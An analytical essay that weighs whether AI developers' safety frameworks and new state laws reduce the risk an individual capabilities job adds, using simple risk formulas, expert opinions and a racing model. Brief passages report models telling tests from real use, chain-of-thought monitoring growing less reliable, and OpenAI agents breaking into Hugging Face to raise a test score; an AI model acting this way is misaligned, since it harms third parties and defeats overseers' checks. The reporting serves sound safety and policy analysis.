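# Internal governance commitments at AI developers and their effect on the risk of capabilities work

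## What AI developers promise and what capabilities staff do

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023, these companies and others have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and hold back models they cannot make safe enough. A company usually sets out the main promises, known as commitments, in a safety framework, a published document that lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

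The dangers are large, such as a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. The same companies pay much of their staff to make models more capable, which brings those dangers closer. Engineers with a job offer, board members and regulators therefore have reason to ask how far they can rely on the companies' promises.

### The work

Capabilities work is research and engineering that mainly makes AI models more capable, rather than safer or better understood. Most of it falls within the stages of model development described in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). First, data teams collect text, images and other material from across the internet, delete duplicates, filter out harmful content and put the rest into a form that a model can learn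 from.

Pretraining comes next. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Engineers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but often responds to users in unhelpful or inappropriate ways.

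Post-training makes the base model useful. Staff may train it further on chosen examples of a task or use reinforcement learning, in which they set tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Scores for some tasks come from human judgement, but a program can often check answers in mathematics and code. Staff alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, and other engineers then write the software that lets it browse, remember and carry out long tasks as an agent.

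Individual jobs span these stages. In one posting, Anthropic asks a single hire to research model architecture, algorithms, data processing and optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights), to design and analyse experiments, and to make the training infrastructure more efficient and reliable.

Capabilities researchers spend much of the day on experiments. A researcher has an idea for a better algorithm or mix of data, tries it on a small scale, finds the bugs, reads the results and argues for including it in the next large training run. These trials cost money, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which draws on interviews with five researchers at leading companies, identifies computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck even if AI did all the thinking.

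The share of the work done by people is also changing. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interviewed AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They all expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging, with people still doing most of the work of forming hypotheses and analysing results. The coding part of that forecast came true early, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. In 2026, Epoch AI published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a first attempt to list all the tasks involved in a frontier company's research. It lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, and Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI can automate it.

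These jobs do not all advance the frontier equally. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gave its impression that building bigger models on more data sped up progress the most, and that fine-tuning and other work after pretraining did less. That ranking is now out of date, because gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, according to Bengio and colleagues. Someone who took a reinforcement learning job today based on the older advice would probably underestimate how much the job advances capabilities.

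### Where safety work starts

Safety work aims to make models less dangerous or better understood. 80,000 Hours count several kinds of job under this head:

- research on alignment, meaning methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend;
- interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model;
- the design of company policies for releasing models safely;
- information security, which keeps thieves away from the weights.

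They think the vast majority of other jobs at a frontier company, including those in marketing and business, mainly help the company succeed and bring more powerful AI sooner.

In practice, alignment and capabilities work overlap. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Most researchers regard this as an alignment technique, since it makes models easier to control. It also made them far more useful, and 80,000 Hours concede that it has arguably sped up the whole field. They guess that a lot of alignment research still lowers risk on balance, but add that people disagree sharply about which research has done so.

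Job advertisements don't always make clear whether a role involves safety or capabilities work. Anthropic describes a post on its pretraining team, which builds the company's next generation of language models, as a contribution to "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems". In a different posting, Anthropic lists scaling reward model training to much larger models as a representative project, which could make models easier to control, more useful or both. A data engineer who removes dangerous knowledge from a training set is also doing safety work, whatever the team is called.

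This is why the definition above depends on a job's main effect. The test is whether the model would be less capable or more dangerous if nobody did the work. If it would be both, the larger difference decides, though for some jobs nobody can say with confidence which is larger. An applicant will learn more from a list of the projects planned for the next year than from the job title.

### Commitments in if-then form

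Most safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development if they aren't ready. The company does not promise to stop building more capable models. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the reasoning in detail. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, so he writes as an advocate, though he is fairly candid about the difficulties.

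Karnofsky's main example is a hypothetical model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Under the commitment, the company may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A company that cannot yet do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

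The ability described in the "if" clause is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the ability to arrive next year can sign the same commitment as people who expect it never to arrive. The second group thinks it will have to do little more than some testing.

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people build the weapon would be to give determined novices a laboratory and the model, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Developers instead use easier tests, most often questions about chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail at the real task. These tests work well for ruling out danger from weak models, but when a strong model passes them, the company loses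 that evidence of safety and still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

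### From pledges to laws

The first widely noticed promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included internal and external security testing before release. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced the other two. Karnofsky observes that, in these early versions, Anthropic and OpenAI tied particular safeguards to particular levels of capability, while Google DeepMind left the safeguards for each level to be decided case by case. Also in May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to have similar frameworks by the next summit, in France in February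 2025. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

Legislators then began to require the practice. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a large developer as one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

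Before 2026, a developer that didn't comply with its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. In California, it now risks a civil penalty. But the company still largely decides what the framework contains, including its thresholds. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law is designed so that companies, which hold much of the expertise, devise the practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check.

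Two more states have passed similar laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July with a law that includes what another firm, DLA Piper (2026), calls the first state requirement for outside audits of AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's framework and audit duties do not start until January 2028.

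The European Union reached a similar result through its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice. Companies that sign the code promise to create, implement and update a framework, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed, and that its powers to enforce the Act's obligations began on August 2, 2026.

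The American part of this may change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### What stands between a promise and a result

A published framework has an effect only if people inside the company act on it, sometimes against the company's interests and their own. Review, incentives and oversight all affect whether they will. Review is the internal procedure for deciding whether a model may be trained further, used inside the company or released. Incentives are the rewards and penalties, such as pay, shares, promotion and access to computing power, that encourage or discourage staff and managers from keeping the company's commitments. Oversight is scrutiny of management by people it does not control, such as independent directors,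 auditors and outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 addresses company oversight more directly than staff incentives. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it uses third parties to assess the risks, and what internal governance ensures that all this happens. None of the framework's ten required topics concerns pay or shares. The act's closest provision on incentives is its protection for employees who report serious dangers or violations, described in the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

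Suppose an engineer finds a way to make pretraining more efficient, and her employer's next model reaches a capability threshold some months earlier than it otherwise would have. If the company holds the model there until the safeguards are ready, some of the danger from losing those months may disappear. If it finds a reason to go ahead, her work has the same effect as if the company had promised nothing. And if a rival picks up her method, her employer's framework doesn't govern how the rival uses it. Does an employer's promise change the effect of an employee's work on the world, and what must the company have in place for it to do so?

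## Estimating what one capabilities job adds to risk

An employer's promise can only lower a risk that the job would otherwise add, so the estimate starts with the job alone, as though the company had promised nothing. A simple version needs two quantities:

baseline contribution = *a* × *k*

Here *a* is the number of days by which the job brings dangerous capability forward, beyond what somebody else in the same post would have done, and *k* is the increase in the chance of an AI catastrophe for each day of preparation lost. If a job brings the date forward by two days and each lost day adds one in a million to that chance, the job adds two in a million.

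Either quantity may be close to zero, and *k* may be negative if an earlier arrival makes the world safer. The formula leaves out any good the person does in the job, such as persuading colleagues to be careful or learning skills for later safety work.

### What eleven experts advised

People who study AI risk disagree widely about capabilities jobs, and the main positions all appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*. The nonprofit asked the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities, and it printed the 11 replies in full. It chose people it knew disagreed, so the number on each side is weak evidence of how common a view is. The replies also predate the first safety framework and the public's first use of a model that reasons at length before answering, since 80,000 Hours drew on them for its career review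 of June 2023.

Three of the eleven experts almost rule out taking a capabilities job. Expert 3 expects that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) arrives well before anyone knows how to direct it toward intended goals, the most overoptimistic team will switch it on, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stop them. On this view, capabilities work hastens the disaster, and nothing the worker learns or teaches colleagues makes up for that. Expert 3 allows an exception for strictly private work by a team that could recognise an unsafe system, but thinks few teams qualify.

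Expert 5 objects most to spreading capabilities by publishing advances, releasing models and code, and making AI look profitable enough to attract newcomers. Expert 9 thinks a handful of very talented people produce a large share of progress, so each one who chooses safety work instead both slows capabilities and speeds up alignment.

Two other experts say it depends. Expert 6 thinks the view that capabilities work is bad because it brings AGI closer is probably right on average but too crude to be much use, since projects differ so much in what they speed up and who can see the results. Expert 4 sees considerations of similar size on both sides. Reaching AGI sooner leaves less time for alignment and for careful people to reach senior posts, but it also means fewer organisations will be building AGI at the most dangerous moment.

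Experts 8 and 10 think people worry too much about acceleration. Expert 10 agrees that speeding up AI development is bad, other things being equal, but considers one engineer's effect small and easy to outweigh. Expert 8 finds the line between safety and capabilities too blurry to base career decisions on, and points out that companies spend billions on capabilities whether or not one more worried person joins them.

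The remaining four are harder to group. Expert 1 thinks that what a junior person learns probably does more good than their work does harm. Expert 2 defends alignment research closely tied to capabilities. Expert 7 would accept some capabilities work if the benefit were large, but is sceptical by default. Expert 11 cares mostly about trust between the leading companies and would take a job that noticeably improved it, but would consider keeping quiet at work about an insight that brought AGI forward by six months.

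Much of this disagreement is about the sizes of *a* and *k*. Expert 9 thinks *a* can be large, while Expert 10 thinks it is usually small. Expert 3 puts *k* far higher than Expert 8 does.

### How many days one job is worth

Expert 8 offers the only number in the survey that bears directly on *a*. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher is an increase of 1 in 6,000. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, each year of an extra person's work would advance the field by 365/6,000 of a day, or about an hour and a half.

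That estimate is probably too low for a job at a frontier developer. Most conference authors don't work on the largest models, and Expert 6 wouldn't count most academic machine learning as work on the bottlenecks to AGI. If the relevant group were 600 people, the same calculation would give about 15 hours a year, and someone ten times as productive as the average member would account for about six days.

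Progress does not rise in proportion to headcount, because a new hire has to share the computing power that Forethought identified as the likely bottleneck.

The risk a job adds therefore depends on the kind of work. An engineer who makes training more efficient lets everyone else run more experiments, which is why Expert 6 worries most about better architectures, optimizers, hardware and low-precision arithmetic for training large models. Expert 6 expects less effect from work that only suits today's hardware or closely resembles what others are already doing.

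Individual ideas may also matter less than they seem to. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes new algorithms in *An Alien Mind* largely as discoveries along the path of scaling, and observes that meaningful ones tend to come with access to computing power. If he is right, a researcher who finds a new method has often found it only a few weeks or months before someone else with similar chips would have.

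Automation makes the estimate harder still. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the company's account of using AI to speed up its research. As AI does more of that work, an ordinary researcher's share of it presumably shrinks, while the share of those building the automated researcher grows because each improvement they make speeds up later research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards building an automated researcher, so jobs on that project may now have the highest *a*.

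Seniority usually raises *a*, since senior staff decide what many other people work on. This applies outside research too. Expert 1 singles out senior fundraising and publicity roles, which can greatly increase a company's capabilities while teaching little that is useful for safety work.

Publication matters because *a* is the number of days until dangerous capability first exists anywhere. A secret improvement at a company a year behind the leader may barely change that date, while a published one can help every developer. Secrecy only partly limits the effect on other companies, though. 80,000 Hours warns that progress at one company can speed up its rivals through leaks or by provoking them to race, but also notes that companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's gain may slow another.

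The value of *a* can also change after someone takes the job. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. He joined in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning and left in 2026 after leading a research infrastructure team, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. An applicant who relied on the aim of not accelerating the frontier would have set *a* too low.

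### Whether someone else would do the work

Replaceability is the largest correction to *a*. Let *w* be the number of days that the work would be worth if the post otherwise stayed empty, and let *r* be the share that would have happened anyway. Then

*a* = *w* × (1 − *r*)

Frontier developers attract large numbers of applicants, but 80,000 Hours thinks this isn't that strong a reason to put *r* close to 1 and conclude that the job adds almost nothing. A job offer is some evidence that the company expects better work from this candidate than from the next one. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case another person adds to the total.

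The strength of the reply depends on the job and on how the company hires. For a junior post with many good candidates, the gap between first and second choice may be tiny and is hard to measure in interviews. For a post that needs a rare specialist, the second choice may be much worse or may not exist. If the company has ten places and will fill all ten, *r* could be high, but if it hires everyone who meets its standard, a refusal leaves it one person short and *r* is close to zero. Applicants can learn something about this by asking how long the post has been open and whether the team would take two people.

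The effect of declining a job also depends on what the runner-up would otherwise have done. Suppose an applicant declines, and the company hires the runner-up away from a rival. The rival then recruits a replacement from somewhere else, and so on, until a post stays empty or someone enters frontier work who would otherwise have done something different. Replaceability across the field therefore depends on how many capable newcomers are available at the end of the chain, and a long queue for one job is weak evidence about that number.

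Some people see replaceability as a reason to take the job. When Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that even safety researchers should stay away from the leading companies, a commenter replied that the work would happen regardless, so it was better done by someone who cared about safety. The commenter added that managers find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team.

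This is coherent if the replacement would be equally skilled and less careful. But the commenter also expects the replacement to be less skilled, in which case turning down the job does slow the company. The supposed influence needs separate evidence, and 80,000 Hours, which is far friendlier to these jobs than Ellen, advises against making influence a big reason for joining.

Ellen replies that he would rather see less talented people in these posts, and that judging each decision separately misses what a community can do by refusing together. He has a point about the arithmetic. If a hundred qualified people each take the job because someone else would, each may be counting on the other ninety-nine. A hundred refusals would leave a gap even if one might change very little, so *r* is lower for the group than for any one member.

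### What a lost day costs

A day of preparation only helps if people use it. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the point that making each generation of AI safe takes time. He thinks this would hold even if AI did most of the alignment research, because how long the AI had to work would still matter.

In Expert 3's example of how *k* behaves, a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity would survive for five years after AGI arrived. Half the problem could be solved in those five years. The other half would take ten years of work before AGI arrived, so if AGI arrived after nine years, the solution would come too late.

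In that example, one day matters a great deal if AGI is due in almost exactly ten years, but makes no difference if it is due in two years or forty. Nobody knows the real deadline, so *k* has to be an average over many possible futures, and in most of them one day changes nothing. A sensible value for *k* can therefore be very small even for someone who thinks the overall danger is large.

When the day is lost also matters. Expert 8 believed that shortening the wait in 2023 sacrificed little safety compared with the benefit of being better placed when the critical period came. That argument is much weaker now than it was then. Pachocki strongly expects that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He also believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly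 at full speed for much longer. If the critical period is this close, days lost today reduce the time that Expert 8 wanted to protect.

Some work may also add risk that a count of days doesn't measure. One of OpenAI's main safety methods is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A pretraining engineer might therefore make the next model harder to check as well as speed up its arrival, so *k* should be higher for that job than for one that only affects when the model arrives.

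One argument for a lower *k* is that developers may waste the extra time. The blogger felipecalerof warns in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that lingering just short of a dangerous capability gives thieves longer to steal the weights and more groups time to catch up, so a delay without useful preparation could do net harm. There is at least some interest in using the time better. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary. Until those tools exist, however, much of any day gained will probably go into training the next model.

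The other argument, which Pachocki considers the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, is that people will need them to secure computer systems and guard against dangerous AI built by others. Getting these models earlier could therefore help in some areas, provided that defenders have them before attackers have anything comparable. In the same essay, Pachocki says he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, and he doesn't use the defence argument to justify racing.

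### Spare computing power

Another argument is that delay now can make progress more sudden later. Suppose researchers stopped finding better methods for two years while factories went on producing chips. When research resumed, developers could put the accumulated chips to work at once, and models might go from harmless to dangerous in two training runs instead of ten. Safety researchers would then have much less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do serious damage. 80,000 Hours calls this a hardware overhang, which is the usual term. Expert 6 describes a similar effect with money, where heavier spending on training now leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending around the time of AGI.

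If this is right, a job that speeds up progress today might make later progress slower and safer, and *k* could be negative. But the argument assumes that the supply of chips grows regardless of what AI developers do. Ellen disputes this, pointing out that the companies were buying enough chips to cause a shortage, which encourages manufacturers to make more. Slower progress would presumably weaken that demand. 80,000 Hours makes a related complaint about OpenAI. The company has argued that building and releasing AI quickly gives society more time to adapt, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pursuing large ventures to expand the supply of computing power.

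Carlsmith counts overhangs among the real downsides of restraint, and they might be serious after a long pause that stopped research but left the chip factories running. The concern applies much less to a single job. If one engineer is absent, colleagues will use the chips, and a three per cent improvement is still three per cent if it arrives a year late. A sudden jump requires many delayed improvements to arrive together. Even for the industry as a whole, Expert 6 thinks the benefit of reducing overhangs is limited, since spending more on training usually involves work on the bottlenecks as well, and some alignment research doesn't need the most capable models.

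### People who joined, stayed or left

Anonymous experts in the survey argued about how much acceleration matters. More recently, people inside the companies have argued about this publicly under their own names, and several of them agree that the danger is extreme.

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company is acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not that it is fake. He also objected to private companies deciding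 alone to build this technology.

Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and says that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less confident of this than he would like. As a first approximation, he expects an employee to strengthen the employer's effect, whether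 good or bad, but he thinks a particular job can push the other way.

Hubinger works on alignment and Carlsmith on how a model should behave, so their choices don't show that either would be comfortable making models more capable. Of the three, only Coxon did that work, and he left the industry. A pretraining engineer can't justify staying with Carlsmith's point about particular jobs, because the engineer's main output is the acceleration itself. The case for staying then depends largely on the employer being better than its rivals.

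Leaving can also have effects that *a* × *k* doesn't measure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views and that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Few resignations get that much attention, so other employees can't count on it.

### Whether taking part is wrong anyway

By the reasoning so far, a high enough *r* would make almost any job acceptable. Many people reasonably find that hard to accept, since we don't usually excuse a getaway driver because the gang had another driver available. On AI, 80,000 Hours likewise sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing work that you believe is harmful overall, even if it would get done anyway.

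The broadest version condemns all frontier capabilities work. Its supporters argue that the work carries a serious chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk, that nobody has an adequate plan to prevent this, and that anyone who knowingly helps shares the responsibility, however small their contribution. Expert 5 comes close to this view, objecting to work that spreads capabilities both as a matter of duty and because of its consequences. Ellen extends the view to safety research inside the companies, because that research can make products more useful, inspire new capabilities and help the companies recruit idealistic people.

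Carlsmith doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it, and he thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. He still has a fairly strong intuition that some people at AI companies are right to work there, including the safety researchers he knows.

He also considers the idea that each participant should follow the policy they would want all participants to follow. He thinks this fails to show that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does. That answer seems less convincing for an individual engineer. Many applicants for the same job have read the same arguments and face a similar choice, so one person's reasoning is a fair guide to what the others will do.

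The absolute view also makes it hard to decide where to stop. Chip designers, electricity suppliers and paying customers all help frontier developers too, and few people would condemn all of them equally. 80,000 Hours considers it too dogmatic to say that nobody may ever risk harm as part of a plan to do more good, but it is wary of such plans because people can use them to justify unethical actions.

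Someone who accepts the moral objection can't answer it by showing that the company would have hired someone else (a low value of *a*). They still need a view about *k*, because the objection only applies if the work is harmful. An employer's promise would answer the objection only if it made the work itself safe enough to do.

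## Working out how a commitment could change the estimate

A commitment can make an employer's models safer, change how fast the employer develops them, and influence rivals and governments. Most of these effects happen no matter who takes the job, so an applicant can't count all of them when judging the effect of one more engineer.

### How a commitment can lower risk

If a developer keeps its commitments, the most direct benefit is that its own models are less likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

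A commitment can also slow the developer down. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an example that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in October 2026 while answering criticism. By his account, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models by February but limited them to a few partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that measure, the company held back general release for about half of its eight-month lead. But delaying general release doesn't by itself slow research on the next model.

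Rivals may copy a safety practice. Anthropic says that they do, though it has an interest in saying so. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Legislators may copy the commitment too, as they did with safety frameworks. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's law and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his full reply to Calvin.

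### How a commitment can add risk

A good reputation attracts talented people, and many of them will do capabilities work. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and customers sometimes respond in a similar way. If he is right, the company's promises have helped it build more capable models sooner, which raises *a* for the company as a whole.

Commitments may also make an industry look better governed than it is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks letting AI companies shape their own regulation is a mistake. He complains that Anthropic mainly wants governments to require what it already does, which gives it an advantage over its competitors. He also expects the industry to capture any outside monitors who lack government authority.

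The worst case is a promise that delays or replaces a stronger law. Calvin objected, among other things, to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

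It is hard to say how much voluntary promises have delayed regulation. Three states have legislated since the first safety frameworks appeared, so the frameworks didn't prevent regulation. They may have weakened it, since the California law lets each company choose most of what its framework contains.

### The full formula

Anthropic's case for building dangerous technology at all is that somebody else would otherwise be in front. Lawfare quotes the company's description of this as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers at the frontier are better than the alternative. To test that argument for a single job, the estimate needs three more quantities:

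- *m* is the amount by which the job raises the chance that this developer leads when AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.
- *e* is how much lower the chance of catastrophe is if this developer leads and carries out its commitment, compared with a lead by a rival.
- *q* is the holding probability, the chance that the developer carries out the commitment when doing so is costly.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *R* if a rival leads. If this developer leads and keeps its promise, the chance is *R* − *e*. If it leads and breaks its promise, assume that it is no safer than the rival, so the chance is *R* again. On average, then, a lead by this developer lowers the risk by *q* × *e*, and a job that makes the lead more likely by *m* lowers it by *m* × *q* × *e*. The risk contribution is

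*C* = *a* × *k* − *m* × *q* × *e*

where *a* and *k* are the days of acceleration and the risk per lost day, as before.

The job adds no risk overall if *q* = (*a* × *k*) / (*m* × *e*). If *a* × *k* is larger than *m* × *e*, even a promise that is certain to hold can't make up for the acceleration. An applicant who reaches that conclusion doesn't need to read the company's framework.

A strong commitment may therefore do a lot of good and still barely change the case for taking a capabilities job. If a developer is almost certain to lead anyway, its commitment lowers the risk by nearly *q* × *e* whether or not the applicant joins. The applicant's *m* is close to zero, while *a* may be large, because improvements at the leading company bring the whole frontier forward. At a company far behind, *a* and *m* may both be close to zero. The commitment most strengthens the case for taking the job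 in a close race, where one person's work might affect who wins without much affecting when.

The value of *e* depends on which rival would lead instead. According to CA23, Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. This is some reason to think *e* is above zero for Anthropic if OpenAI is the alternative, but the comparison may not hold at much higher levels of capability.

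Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that being first is crucial only if AI improves explosively, because otherwise the losers can steal the methods and catch up. Someone who expects gradual progress should set *e* low, since a company's brief lead would matter little. Someone who expects explosive progress can set *e* higher, but should usually set *k* higher too, because lost preparation time would be harder to recover.

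### What the formula leaves out

The new term covers the first benefit, safer models at the leading developer, but not slowing down. A halt at a capability threshold lowers *a*, because it uses up some of the days that an engineer saved. It also lowers *m*, because rivals catch up, and a developer with a high *q* will sometimes lose its lead by keeping its commitment.

The effect of rivals copying a commitment is harder to include in the estimate. If every company adopted the same effective safeguards, total risk would fall, but so would *e*, because it would matter less which company led. So when a commitment spreads, the case for helping the company that introduced it to win becomes weaker. An engineer can claim some credit for the spread only if their work gave the company more influence over its rivals.

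The estimate also omits effects on laws, recruitment, investment, legitimacy and delays to regulation. Most of these come from the company's existence and size, and one engineer accounts for a tiny share of them. A board member or regulator should give them far more weight, because one decision by either can change the whole company's behaviour.

### The three parts of the holding probability

A costly promise only holds if three things happen in order. Someone has to see the danger, someone with authority has to decide to act, and the decision has to survive the pressure to reverse it. The holding probability is the product of three chances:

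*q* = P(danger seen) × P(decision to act, if seen) × P(decision survives, if made)

Each chance is conditional on the step before it succeeding. If all three are 80 per cent, *q* is only about 51 per cent. If one of them is 20 per cent, *q* can't be higher than that, however high the other two are.

No one can see the danger until the company runs a suitable test and gets an accurate result. This is becoming harder as models get better at telling tests from real use. The company is also less likely to see the danger if it tests too late or interprets ambiguous results in its own favour.

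In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A later Axios report, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), describes the pause as covering parts of OpenAI's frontier development. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI will act on a danger everyone can see. But it came after the attack, so we can't infer much from it about whether the company's tests would have caught the problem in time.

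A company under pressure from customers, investors, staff or a rival's new model may give in by changing the commitment itself. Calvin's complaints include the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not the change was justified, an estimate of *q* should cover only commitments the company still makes.

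The three chances also affect one another. Managers who expect a halt to be very expensive have a reason not to look too hard for the result that would require it. A record of keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence about *q*.

### Why competing teams cut corners

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this pressure. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

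A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is its hostility towards the rival. (The paper writes *h* as *e*, which already has another meaning here.) At *h* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *h* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *h* to it, so it gains ε × *s* × *h*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

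*s* = μ/(*h* × *n*)

or at total safety, if that formula gives more than 1. At this point, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a few simple cases:

| Teams (*n*) | Hostility (*h*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
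|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
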